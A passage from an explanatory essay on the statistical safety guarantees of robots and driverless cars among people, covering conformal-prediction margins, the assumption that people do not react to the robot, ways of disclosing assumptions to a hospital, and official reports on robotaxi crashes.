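For 1,000 runs this gives $\bar{\alpha} \approx 0.061$, so the measured radius $q$ is the 939th smallest error, rather than the 901st that the ordinary method would take. This larger radius lets the designers say with 95% confidence that this particular batch gives at least 90% coverage, whereas the ordinary guarantee is an average over the batches they might have collected. With fewer than 150 runs, $\bar{\alpha}$ is negative and the method gives no radius.

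The second part needs a number $\beta$ for how sensitive people are to the robot. If the robot's controls change by some amount, each person's path may change by at most $\beta$ times that amount. Writing $\pi_j$ for the policy in episode $j$, the next radius must satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta\,\|\pi_{j+1} - \pi_j\|.$$

This is still circular, because the planner needs $r_{j+1}$ to compute $\pi_{j+1}$. One version of the correction deals with this by search, running the planner with different radii until it finds the smallest that satisfies the inequality. The other uses a second number, $L$, for how much the planner's policy changes when the radius changes. The product $\kappa = \beta L$ is the feedback gain, the number of metres by which people's paths may shift for each metre of change in the margin. It is then enough that

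$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|.$$

If the measured radius is smaller than the current one, the margin can shrink, and the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa\, r_j}{1 + \kappa}.$$

This is a weighted average of the measured radius and the old one. The more strongly people may react, the closer the new margin stays to the old one.

In the entrance hall, the gain $\kappa$ is 0.5. The rule gives $(0.3 + 0.5 \times 2.4)/1.5 = 1$ m, exactly the distance visitors need, whereas the engineer had gone straight to 0.3 m. If the designers had estimated the gain at only 0.2, the rule would have given 0.65 m when visitors needed almost 1.18 m. The guarantee therefore depends on the designers' estimate of the gain. A low estimate undermines it in the same way as the no-influence assumption, which sets the gain to zero.

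When people turn out to be less predictable than the current margin allows, the margin has to grow, and the formula becomes

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j - \kappa\, r_j}{1 - \kappa}.$$

Suppose the gain is 0.6, the current radius is 1 m and the measured radius is 1.2 m. The new radius is then 1.5 m. The radius grows by 50 cm to cover a 20 cm shortfall because a larger radius also changes the driving, and people may respond to that change. As the gain approaches 1, the new radius grows without limit, so this formula only works for gains below 1.

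### Quadcopters that already avoided each other

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also tested the correction on a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, which flew among five others. Each episode had 200 runs for calibration and another 100 for measuring the results. The starting radius was 8 m, the gain was 0.6 and the first measured radius was about 1.31 m. The first update was therefore

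$$r_1 = \frac{1.31 + 0.6 \times 8}{1.6} = 3.82 \text{ m}.$$

Of the 3.82 m radius, 1.31 m covers the errors already observed. The remaining 2.51 m covers changes the other drones might make in response to the new policy. It is 0.6 times the change in radius from 8 m to 3.82 m.

By the fifth update the radius was about 1.02 m. The rule never sets a radius below the one just measured, so the other drones' errors must have been smaller than in the first episode. The drone could also fly straighter, and its score for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. With the margin fixed at 1.31 m, it made less progress.

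No drone collided under any of the four rules tested, including the ones with fixed margins. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to a small distribution shift. They had trained the five other drones together in an environment where every drone aimed to avoid collisions. Those drones had already learned to fly among drones that avoid them, so the change in policy hardly altered their behaviour.

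The margins were also very large compared with the drones. The simulator counts a collision when two drones come within about 11.5 cm of each other, and the fixed margin was more than eleven times that distance, so a drone could leave its region by half a metre without hitting anything. Also, 100 runs without a collision rule out only a collision rate above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The quadcopter study is therefore good evidence that the correction can remove unnecessary caution, but it provides little evidence about whether the correction prevents accidents. It also suggests that the same flaw in a certificate can matter much less in one place than in another. For example, the flaw may matter less around porters who have learned to keep clear of the robot, who are a bit like the trained drones, than around first-time visitors.

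### What the correction assumes instead

The proof requires that a small change in the robot's controls changes each person's path by a proportionately small amount. But people's responses often change abruptly. In the gymnasium trials by Vassallo and colleagues, for example, some walkers switched from passing in front of the robot to passing behind it. Suppose a visitor keeps walking at 1.4 m/s when the hospital robot approaches at 0.99 m/s, but stops if it approaches at 1 m/s. A change of 1 cm/s in the robot's speed then changes the visitor's position two seconds later by 2.8 m. The sensitivity $\beta$ would have to be at least 280, and larger if an even smaller change in speed made the visitor stop.

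In practice the correction may need less than this. Coverage depends on how far the 90th percentile of the errors moves, and if visitors have different thresholds, a slight change in driving will affect only a few of them. The percentile could then change smoothly even if each visitor's behaviour changes abruptly. This is a reasonable defence, but the experiment doesn't test it because the simulated pedestrian never stops suddenly.

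Even for smooth reactions, a guaranteed value of $\beta$ may be too large to be useful. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula that compounds the worst possible reaction at every step, so the result grows exponentially with the length of the trip. For their simulated pedestrian, the formula gives roughly 190, even leaving out distances below 0.8 m, where the push can change direction very abruptly. Changing the car's velocity by 1 cm/s would then require 1.9 m of extra margin. They acknowledge that the bound can be far too conservative and suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead. The designers would try a range of margins, record how much the policy and people's paths change, and use the steepest change they find. The chance that this estimate is too low reduces the confidence in the guarantee.

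Driving a robot close to people to find out how they react is harmless in a simulator. In a hospital, somebody would have to do this with visitors before any guarantee covered driving so close. Tests with informed volunteers might avoid this, although volunteers who expect the robot may react less than visitors do.

The designers also need a first margin that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider this a natural assumption because one can usually choose a margin large enough for any policy the robot may follow. The drones had room for an 8 m margin. In a corridor 3 m wide, a margin that allows for people who stop suddenly would keep the robot from passing anyone, so the first recordings would show how people behave around a parked robot.

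A gain below 1 is enough for each update to be safe, but the proof that the margin settles at a stable value needs a gain below 1/3. In that proof, the bound on the distance from the stable value is multiplied at each episode by

$$\frac{2\kappa}{1-\kappa},$$

apart from an error due to the limited number of recordings. At the gain of 0.6 used for the drones, this factor is 3, so the bound triples every time and promises nothing. The drones' margin settled anyway. A likely explanation is that it was mostly shrinking, and for a shrinking margin the factor is $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, here 0.75. Nothing in this weakens the guarantee for a single episode. But an auditor should not cite the convergence theorem for the quadcopters, and would also want to know how the designers arrived at 0.6.

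Each update is sound with 95% confidence. The reported results cover the car's margins up to episode 19, and over 19 updates the separate 5% risks could add up to 95%. At these settings, the theory therefore guarantees only a 5% chance that all 19 updates were sound. The designers can fix this by allowing a smaller risk at each update, which requires more recordings or wider margins.

Finally, the rule accounts for changes in the robot's policy, but not for other changes in the people it meets. If visitors get used to the robot between episodes, or a new clinic brings in patients on crutches, the last batch of recordings may no longer be a sound basis for the next margin. An episode of 1,000 runs takes time in a real building, which gives people longer to change.

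### Other repairs and their assumptions

Binny and Dixit replace the no-influence assumption in a different way. They recalibrate in rounds, moving the margin most of the way towards each new measurement, until it stops changing. Their guarantee holds only once it has stopped. To prove that it will stop, they assume that the margin's sensitivity to behaviour, multiplied by behaviour's sensitivity to the margin, is less than 1. In the three-vehicle simulation they stopped after four rounds, when the margins had nearly stopped changing, but the margins started to change again if they continued. The miss rate at the stopping point was 11.03%, slightly above the 10% allowed. Retraining the predictor in each round as well reduced it to 7.10%. A certificate based on this method would need to state how the designers knew that the margin had stopped changing.

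In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the robot recalibrates while it drives. It makes a plan, simulates how the crowd would react, calibrates its margins on the simulated people and plans again. This avoids experiments on real visitors, but the guarantee holds only if the plan stops changing, a feasible plan exists and the simulated people behave like real ones. The researchers used ORCA, the program for simulated walkers, to control both the robot's internal simulation and the test crowd, so the tests did not check the last condition. They acknowledge this gap and leave real crowds to future work.

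The stated guarantee is also weaker than it looks. It allows a 5% failure rate for each person at each predicted step, and these risks add up. With ten people and five steps, the lower bound on the probability that the robot stays clear of everyone is $1 - 0.05 \times 10 \times 5 = -1.5$, which guarantees nothing. For one person over five steps, the bound is 75%.

Huang and colleagues also tested fixed margins calibrated on simulated people with no robot present, and these covered 82% to 85% of cases, above that 75%. The interactive method covered 90% to 93%, but had slightly fewer successful trips. This is the best evidence here that wrongly assuming that the robot doesn't influence people can do little damage. The result probably depends on the simulator, in which people avoid a robot much as they avoid each other, so recordings without the robot already contain most of the relevant behaviour.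 In the car experiment, by contrast, the pedestrian did something the predictor had left out entirely.

Lindemann and colleagues suggested a more general way to allow for change, robust conformal prediction, as a partial remedy for their own planner. In the simplest case, if no prediction error can grow by more than 30 cm, the designers add 30 cm to the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a version of this idea, in which they calculate the amount from people's sensitivity to the robot.

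Rahaman and colleagues use it for changes in the environment. The robot measures something observable, such as traffic density, and a generative model produces synthetic prediction errors for those conditions. The robust margin then only has to cover the difference between the synthetic errors and the real ones. In simulations of ten shifted environments, this kept coverage at the 90% target. But the researchers say the size of the shift can't be known without prior knowledge, and they estimate it from test data. The method handles changes such as a busier corridor, but they leave changes that people make in response to the robot, such as stopping to stare at it, to future work.

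Adaptive conformal prediction, which Dixit and colleagues used in 2022, needs no limit on the shift. After each prediction, the robot checks whether the person stayed inside the region, then widens the margin after a miss or narrows it slightly after a success. For a target of one miss in ten, the margin could grow by 9 cm after a miss and shrink by 1 cm after a success. Nine successes then cancel one miss, so if the margin neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, one prediction in ten must have been a miss. The method works however people behave, even if they react to the robot.

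The guarantee is only about an average, though, and every encounter counts equally in it, whether or not the person reacts to the robot. A robot that spends most of its day near people who ignore it could meet the guarantee through those encounters and still miss nearly every time it approaches someone who reacts.

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, build on this approach, and they also keep track of the occasions when the system can't vouch for its next move. The robot checks each plan against the current margins. If the plan fails, the robot tries a set of fallback moves such as slowing down or turning, and if none of them passes, it brakes. It checks the braking against the margins too, and counts the step as uncertified only if that check also fails. The guarantee is that

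$$\text{violations} \le \delta + r_T + \text{missed people} + \text{uncertified steps},$$

where every term is an average over $T$ steps, a violation is a step on which the robot is closer to someone than its required clearance, and $\delta$ is the target rate. The term $r_T$ allows for the time the margins take to adjust. It shrinks very slowly, in proportion to $1/\log T$. If a tuning constant in its formula is 1, it still adds about 11 percentage points after a million steps. A smaller constant helps, but then the margin jumps to infinity more readily.

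In simulated crowds of up to 12 people, the robot reached its goal in at least 80% of trials and collided in at most 10%. An earlier adaptive method often produced regions so large that the robot ran out of time. However, each setting had only ten trials, and in a separate comparison with the same type of crowd and number of people, Guo and colleagues recorded collisions in 20% of trials. They also ran the system on a four-legged robot. The system's margins do not yet allow for sensor errors in locating people.

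| Method | What it assumes in place of no influence | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | People's response has a known limit, and the first margin is safe | Target coverage in each episode, with stated confidence |
| Binny and Dixit | Responses are weak enough for repeated calibration to settle | Target coverage once the margins have settled |
| Huang and colleagues | A simulator reproduces people's responses, and the plan settles | A bound on risk for the current plan |
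| Rahaman and colleagues | The environment is observable and the remaining shift has a known limit; excludes responses to the robot | Target safety over a whole trip |
| Guo and colleagues | No limit on people's responses, but the robot must log missed people and uncertified steps | A long-run average rate of violations |

Some of these assumptions would be easier to audit in the hospital than others. The robot can log its uncertified steps, but it can't log a person it failed to see, so someone would have to compare its records with a separate camera. A camera could also measure how crowded the corridor is. To check a simulator, the auditor would need recordings of visitors near the robot while it drives as it will in service. A limit on people's sensitivity is the hardest to check, because the auditor has to see how the same kinds of visitors respond to at least two ways of driving, and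 the hospital may be reluctant to try the most informative one.

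## What 104 research papers disclose, and what a deployer needs to be told

An auditor can check an assumption only if somebody has written it down. The November 2025 survey by Li and colleagues gives a rough idea of what researchers write down. It covers 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 are about verification (proving that a controller is correct), 36 are about designing controllers, and 25 are about runtime assurance (monitoring a machine in use and stepping in when something goes wrong). The survey found 423 assumptions, about four per paper, and 321 guarantees.

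### How few of the assumptions concern people

Li and colleagues read each paper for its guarantees and the stated or implied assumptions behind them. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as well as the word "assume". For each assumption, they noted which guarantee depends on it and the consequence the paper gives for its failure, and they tried to write the assumption as a formula. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels and sorted the labels into four groups. They coded a 10–20% sample twice to check consistency.

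The 423 assumptions have 637 labels in total, because one assumption can have several. Modelling assumptions, which concern the mathematical description of the machine and how faithful it is, account for 53.8% of the labels. External constraints account for 19.0%, physical assumptions (about motors, timing or the starting position, for example) for 18.7%, and assumptions about sensing and perception for 8.5%. The most common label, for the chosen mathematical representation, makes up 35.5% of the total, or about 226 labels, so it applies to more than half of the assumptions.

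The survey's text doesn't give a separate percentage for human behaviour, but an upper limit can be calculated from its other figures. The survey uses four labels for external constraints. Fixed tools such as simulators and risk maps account for 10.0% of all the labels applied, and the environment and other agents for 7.1%. The other two labels, one for human behaviour and one for faults and tampering, together make up 1.9%, or about 12 uses. So at most around 3% of the assumptions carry the label for human behaviour.

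Li and colleagues excluded research on how people interact with robots, "by practical necessity", and most assumptions about people are probably in that research. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), some researchers in that area model a person as an adversary, so that the plan works whatever the person does. Others model the person as a collaborator or as someone whose behaviour is uncertain. Still others don't model the person at all and rely on feedback during the interaction. If the survey had included this work, the share for human behaviour would almost certainly have been higher, so the survey can't show that robot designers forget about people.

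The low figure still matters for a hospital, because robots that work among people often use planners from control research, which the survey does cover. The 2022 crowd planner is an example.

The no-influence assumption also doesn't clearly fit any of the labels. Li and colleagues define the environment label as covering "exogenous" agents, meaning ones that act on the system from outside. A pedestrian who reacts to the robot is not strictly exogenous, but the no-influence assumption in effect treats them as if they were. One coder might file the assumption under the environment, another under human behaviour and a third under the mathematical representation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between some labels are ambiguous. A later survey could add a label for whether an analysis lets the surroundings respond to the machine.

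They also note that their search favoured papers with explicit guarantees, so it probably over-represents verification and under-represents reports from real deployments. They add that papers may omit assumptions because of page limits or academic habit. A robot maker's internal files could therefore contain assumptions that no paper mentions.

### Four guidelines for researchers

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether a guarantee depends on where the robot starts. If it does, they should describe the set of permitted starting states and show how the result changes with the size of that set. Lindemann and colleagues, for example, assume in a footnote that the safety constraint already holds when the trip begins. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover a hospital robot that is already touching someone as it sets off from a crowded lift, however well people behave afterwards.

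Under another guideline, on sensing and perception, researchers should state how much noise, delay and missing data the guarantee can tolerate, and how reliably the machine must detect whatever matters for safety. The survey's model case is a paper by Yang and Ozay. Its guarantee holds if at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing, a condition that anyone with the sensor log can check.

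For neural networks, Li and colleagues ask for a few numbers, such as how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. They also suggest benchmarks in which only the network varies, to test whether a guarantee still holds when the network is replaced.

The last guideline is a template for reporting probabilities:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee}] \ge 1-\alpha\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

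Here $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the randomness in collecting the data and $\Omega$ for the randomness in each trip. If the designers repeated their data collection many times, in at least a share $1-\delta$ of the repetitions the robot would stay safe on at least a share $1-\alpha$ of its trips. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give both numbers for their iterative rule, but the 2022 planner comes with only one. A hospital has only one batch of recordings, so it should ask for both numbers.

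None of the four guidelines covers how people respond to the machine, so a researcher could follow all four and never mention the no-influence assumption. The guidelines address the gaps that the survey found, and the survey excluded the field where this gap would have been most visible. The advice on sensors would extend naturally to this assumption. A paper could report how far its guarantee falls when people react to the machine on 1%, 5% or 20% of trips, just as it might for missing measurements.

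Li and colleagues also invite readers to submit more papers through a form called *Collecting Papers on Assumptions and Guarantees in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Contributors must enter the assumptions and guarantees, but the question "What happens if assumptions do not hold?" is optional. That is reasonable for a literature database, but the answer to that question is the most useful part for a hospital.

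### What gets lost between the laboratory and the hospital

In *Assumptions in computer science*, a keynote abstract, Esteves-Veríssimo writes that designers usually state their assumptions and then prove the design correct under them. "From a mathematical viewpoint, we are done," he writes. Stopping there does limited damage among researchers. A colleague who wants to use the result has the theorem and its conditions on the same page, and if an assumption turns out to be false, the usual consequence is a failed simulation.

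Suppose a doctoral student proves a 95% guarantee for a delivery robot, using film of people in a university building to set its margins, then graduates and takes a job elsewhere. A company adopts her software, fits faster motors and puts "95% safe" in its brochure. A hospital's purchasing department copies the figure into a tender. The company and the hospital repeated the figure because it is short, but left out its conditions. Nobody lied, but the only person who knew that the figure depends on people ignoring the robot has left, and the robot now drives faster, among patients instead of students.

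*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, warns that downstream users may assume general properties that nobody has demonstrated. It therefore distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and examines what each reported result supports and what it does not prove. A high task completion rate cannot substitute for the missing conditions, because it does not establish that a robot met every constraint on a particular run (*Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, 2026).

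Methods for managing assumptions after a robot leaves the laboratory are still in development, so a hospital that buys one this year needs something simpler. *CAREER*, a notice from the US National Science Foundation, describes the project that funded the survey. The project runs until May 2030 and aims to discover assumptions, validate them before and during use, and help machines recover when one fails. The planned tests involve small racing cars, underwater vehicles and models of street traffic.

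### Disclosure formats that already exist

The best-known formats come from machine learning. A datasheet describes why and how a dataset was collected, what it contains, and what it is and isn't suitable for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations register training data only if it has a datasheet, so that the next user doesn't have to reconstruct earlier decisions. A model card describes a trained model's performance, intended use and limitations. For the hospital robot, a datasheet would describe the film, and a model card would describe the software that predicts where people will walk.

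Either document could mention the no-influence assumption, but only if its author thought of it. A datasheet might accurately record that the film shows 2,000 people in a corridor but omit that no robot was there or, if one was, how it was driving.

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a reporting format for this kind of problem. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to maximise a score, called the reward, but the format suits any system that its makers keep updating from data. They argue that issuing a new model card after every update would not be enough, because model cards don't record why the designers chose an approach or what evidence would challenge their assumptions. A system can also change while everything the user sees stays the same, as a hospital robot might after an overnight software update.

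A Reward Report separates three kinds of feedback. In the corridor, control feedback is the robot braking when it detects a visitor. Behaviour feedback is the maker using last month's recordings to change how the robot drives. Exogenous feedback is the hospital changing because of the robot, for example when visitors learn to walk on the far side of the corridor. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish exogenous feedback from ordinary distribution shift because exogenous feedback includes the cause of the shift.

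Their template also asks which changes in the surroundings the designers have left outside the system. For the 2022 planner, an honest answer would be "people's reactions to the robot". The designers must also name events that would make them revisit the report, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold, and log what they changed and why.

The Reward Report is the closest existing format to what a hospital needs, but none of its 26 headings covers which step of a proof depends on an assumption. The published examples cover a chatbot, a game-playing program, film recommendations and traffic control, so nobody has shown how the format would work for a robot in a corridor. Gilbert and colleagues also present no test of whether readers of a Reward Report make better decisions.

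Newer formats supply some of what is missing. *Policy Cards* (2025) criticises model cards for describing a system without setting rules for its use, and proposes a machine-readable document with conditions of use, audit criteria and instructions on when to refer a problem to someone else. *RoboLineage* (2026), which is specific to robots, keeps linked records of the robot's safety limits, the exact data behind each training run and the approval for each release, including which earlier version to restore if something goes wrong. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) turns researchers' practical experience into flip cards for use before, during and after a deployment, and each team picks the cards it considers relevant.

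| Format | What it describes | Does it capture people's reactions to the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The recordings | Only if the author notes whether a robot was present and how it drove |
| Model card | The prediction software at one moment | Only if the author lists them as a limitation |
| Reward Report | The system in use and its history | Yes, by asking what the designers left out and when they will look again |
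| Policy Card | Rules for use | It can turn a known problem into a rule, but somebody has to find the problem first |
| RoboLineage | Versions of data, software and approvals | It can reveal that the driving software changed, which is a reason to check |
| Public-deployment checklist | Steps for a research team | Depends on the cards the team picks |

Model cards and datasheets are popular, but according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), recent studies found that they are often inconsistent or incomplete, and lack a clear purpose or incentives for the organisations that write them. A new, longer form could easily have the same problems. It seems better to write a short entry for each assumption that matters and attach it to a document the maker already produces.

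### One assumption, written out

The entry below is for the invented hospital robot, supposing it uses the 2022 planner with a guarantee of 95% per trip. The maker would date the entry and tie it to a software version.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | The robot's route and speed do not change the probability distribution of people's paths. |
| Where the proof uses it | In the step that treats a new person's prediction error as exchangeable with the recorded errors. The size of every safety margin depends on this step. |
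| Evidence | None from this hospital. The planner's published tests used simulated pedestrians with no described response to the robot. In the gymnasium trials by Vassallo and colleagues, walkers gave up going first in 29% of encounters, but hardly adjusted if they had more than about 1 m to spare. |
| Where it is doubtful | The main entrance, corridor crossings, places with many children or first-time visitors, and anywhere the robot passes within 1 m of people. |
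| Sign of violation | On 10 or more of 100 trips, somebody within 3 m of the robot leaves their prediction region. A separate camera provides the count. |
| Effect on the guarantee | The 95% figure loses its basis. If the robot changes somebody's behaviour on 10% of trips, the most that the proof still supports is 85%. |
| Response | Stop relying on the figure. Keep the robot out of the doubtful places at busy times. Record people near the robot as it will drive in service, and recalculate the margins. |
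| Owner | The maker's head of safety, for the evidence and the margins. The hospital's robot coordinator, for the count, with authority to withdraw the robot at once. |

The threshold of 10 trips in 100 is a compromise. If the true rate is 5%, the most the guarantee allows, chance will produce 10 or more such trips only about 3% of the time, so a false alarm is unlikely. But if the rate has doubled to 10%, a batch of 100 trips will trigger the alarm only about 55% of the time. A first month without an alarm therefore doesn't confirm the assumption, and the hospital has to keep counting.

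The alarm doesn't identify the cause either, since a change in who visits the hospital could set it off even if nobody reacts to the robot. The same camera can help find the cause because it also films people far from the robot. If the predictions are equally poor for them, the recordings probably don't suit the building. If the misses occur mainly close to the robot, its own driving is the likelier cause.

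Slowing the robot down in response may well make it safer, but it also changes the robot's policy, so the maker has to record again before restoring any figure. Restricting the robot to quiet hours doesn't change how it drives, but it then meets more porters and fewer visitors, so this change also needs to be checked against the recordings.

The entry names job roles instead of people because people leave. It also authorizes the hospital to act without waiting for the maker, who may be in another time zone when a trolley is blocking the entrance.

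The hospital manager doesn't need most of this. It would be enough to give the condition behind the safety figure, say that it hasn't been checked, and explain what to do in the meantime: "The 95% safety figure holds only if people walk the same way whether or not the robot is near. Nobody has checked this in your building, so keep the robot out of the entrance hall during visiting hours until we have."

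A notice on the robot for passers-by could read: "This robot may come too close if you stop or turn suddenly. Press the red button to stop it." It omits the probability, which wouldn't help someone decide where to step. It also omits any request to keep walking normally, because that would make visitors responsible for keeping the maker's assumption true.

However, a notice can change how people walk. Some visitors may give the robot more room after reading it, and some children will press the button. Recordings made before the notice went up then no longer quite match how people move in the corridor, so the maker should put the notice on the robot before filming. A notice can't replace wider margins, partly because small children and people with poor sight won't be able to read it.

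### Objections to telling people

Makers may object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. That is hard to believe of the statement itself, since the one for the 2022 planner is already public. The prediction software and the recordings are more sensitive, and the recordings may also show identifiable people. The hospital can manage with the written entry, but a certifier or regulator needs access to the software and recordings to check the evidence, and can examine them in confidence.

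Makers have more reason to withhold the list of doubtful settings, because it shows competitors and customers where the product is weak. A maker who publishes one may lose a sale to a maker who doesn't. But the hospital decides where the robot goes, so it needs that list more than almost anything else in the entry. A purchaser can reduce the disadvantage of publishing by asking every bidder for the same list.

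An insurer also needs to know whether other robots have margins based on the same recordings. A maker might fear that disclosing this will raise its customers' premiums, but a higher premium may be correct if the robots do share recordings. The insurer can check using an identifying number for the dataset, without seeing the recordings. *RoboLineage* already attaches such identifiers to its records.

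The objection about information overload is more serious. The surveyed papers contain about four assumptions each, so a robot that combines ten published methods might have forty, not counting assumptions about its battery and brakes. A nurse who receives a list of forty assumptions will probably read none of them, and the maker can still claim to have told her.

The maker should give each person only the information they can act on. Nurses and porters need to know what a problem looks like and how to stop the robot, while the certifier should get all forty entries. For the manager, the maker should select the few assumptions that are likely to fail in that building and would seriously weaken the guarantee if they did. Because this selection involves judgement, a maker could use it to hide an awkward assumption. The hospital should therefore be able to ask for the full list, and the certifier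 should check what the maker left out of the short one.

Hospitals also have reason to be wary of disclosure, because it may shift liability to them. Once the maker has written that the robot's safety is doubtful in crowded halls, it can blame the hospital for any accident in one. Some of that shift is fair, because a hospital that knows the risk and still sends the robot through the entrance hall at visiting time has made its own decision. Without the disclosure, it would have made the same decision without knowing the risk.

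The shift becomes unfair when the maker hands over a duty that the hospital can't perform. The warning "Use only where people do not react to the robot" is an example, because no hospital can guarantee how its visitors will react, and few could measure it. The hospital can choose corridors and hours, count incidents and withdraw the robot, but only the maker can recalculate the margins. An entry that assigns each task to whoever can do it gives the hospital some protection, since it also records what the maker promised to do. The law determines how far a written warning protects either side, and the European rules on documentation set some minimum duties for makers.

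Makers have the opposite worry, that any doubt they write down will be used as evidence against them after an accident. This gives them a reason to write as little as possible, and may help explain why voluntary documents are so often incomplete. A hospital can counter this incentive before signing the contract by refusing any safety percentage stated without its assumptions.

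## Robotaxis that mispredicted other road users

Official records of driverless-car crashes show what can happen on a public road when a car's software wrongly predicts what people will do. A company that recalls a vehicle or its software in the United States files a public report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Like the 2022 crowd planner, the cars' software predicts where others will go and plans a path around them, though the reports mention no theorem.

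Mispredictions have different causes and need different repairs. If the software guesses wrong about behaviour it knows, such as whether a car will turn or go straight, it needs a better predictor. If it has no category for the behaviour, developers have to add one. If the car's own driving changes how people around it behave, which is called a policy-induced shift, developers need new recordings made near a car that drives the same way. A single crash can't prove such a shift, because investigators can at best establish from its record that the car changed what one person did.

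### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and the software classified her as a vehicle. The software then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before classifying her for a while as "bicycle".

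The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. So it repeatedly treated a woman who was walking steadily across the road as a stationary object, or as traffic moving along the next lane. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

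By then, avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. In such an emergency, the software waited one second before acting, because Uber worried about false alarms, and left the operator to intervene. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

An earlier correct prediction would probably have let the car stop in time. The car was about 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Under Uber's braking limits (deceleration of 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³), it needed about 42 m to stop from the speed it was travelling.

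The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but the same investigation found that the software could predict a mid-block crossing from a person's speed, provided it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian. The design therefore covered jaywalking incompletely rather than omitting it altogether. An auditor who found the assumption that pedestrians use crossings could still have missed a second assumption, which few people would think to write down, that an object keeps its classification from one moment to the next.

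Nothing in the record suggests that the car changed the woman's behaviour. On video she looks towards it only about a second before impact, when she is already in front of it. The crash happened even though the no-influence assumption may well have been true.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as Uber's limits allow even when it can only soften a collision. It also stopped disabling Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed in every variation she kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. In the 17 successes, braking gave her time to walk clear, so a pedestrian who froze at the sight of the car might have fared worse.

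The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. The false assumption mattered because Uber had so few safeguards to catch it.

### A car in the wrong lane

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco began a left turn across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) explains that the software expected this car to turn right into the Cruise car's path, so it braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other car then left its lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

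This was a wrong prediction about familiar behaviour. Cruise argues that the other car's position in a right-turn lane reasonably indicated a right turn, and the police found its driver most at fault. Both points are fair, but software that expects people to obey lane markings will tend to be wrong about the drivers most likely to cause a crash. The other car's speed was also a clue that it might not turn. At 40 mph, even a car near the limit of its tyres' grip needs a curve of about 40 m radius, much wider than a normal city corner, so the driver would have had to brake sharply before turning.

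The record doesn't establish whether the Cruise car influenced the other driver. The driver may have swerved to get around the Cruise car, which had stopped in the intersection, or may have been using the turn lane to pass other traffic and never meant to turn. The filing describes a "sudden change of direction" after the Cruise car braked, but that order of events is only compatible with influence and doesn't prove it.

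Cruise suspended these left turns and shrank its service area, then released a software update on 6 July that improved its cars' predictions. Cruise determined that the updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision, but didn't explain in the filing how it reached that conclusion. If it replayed the other car's recorded path, its evidence that the update works also relies on the no-influence assumption.

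### A car that stopped

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, collided with a car in Las Vegas. The car was edging out at right angles to the road as the robotaxi approached. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the robotaxi predicted the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right, but the car stopped. Nobody was injured. The crash resembles the case of the visitor who stops in the corridor.

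Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a software defect that can occur when the robotaxi is traveling above 40 mph. If a car creeps out of a driveway and then stops, the software may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the robotaxi's lane. The word "confident" suggests that the fault was partly that the software left too little room for error. Software that allowed for both possibilities might have found a path that was safe in either case.

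According to Claims Journal, the other car was "fully yielding to the Zoox robotaxi". The driver was therefore responding to the robotaxi, but not necessarily to how it drove. People leaving a driveway normally give way to any traffic, so ordinary traffic recordings would include such stops. If the driver stopped because the robotaxi slowed down and swerved, then its driving did affect the driver. The filing reports only that the car stopped, so the cause can't be determined here either. Zoox could look for a pattern in its own logs by checking whether cars in driveways stop more often when a robotaxi slows than when it holds its speed.

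Zoox paused its driverless service on the day of the crash. Two days later, after simulation and analysis had shown that the fault was confined to higher speeds, it resumed service only where speeds stayed below 40 mph. It updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April. But the only information in the filing about the update is that it addresses the issue, so an outsider can't tell whether Zoox changed the prediction, the confidence assigned to it or the braking.

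### Hard braking in front of motorcyclists

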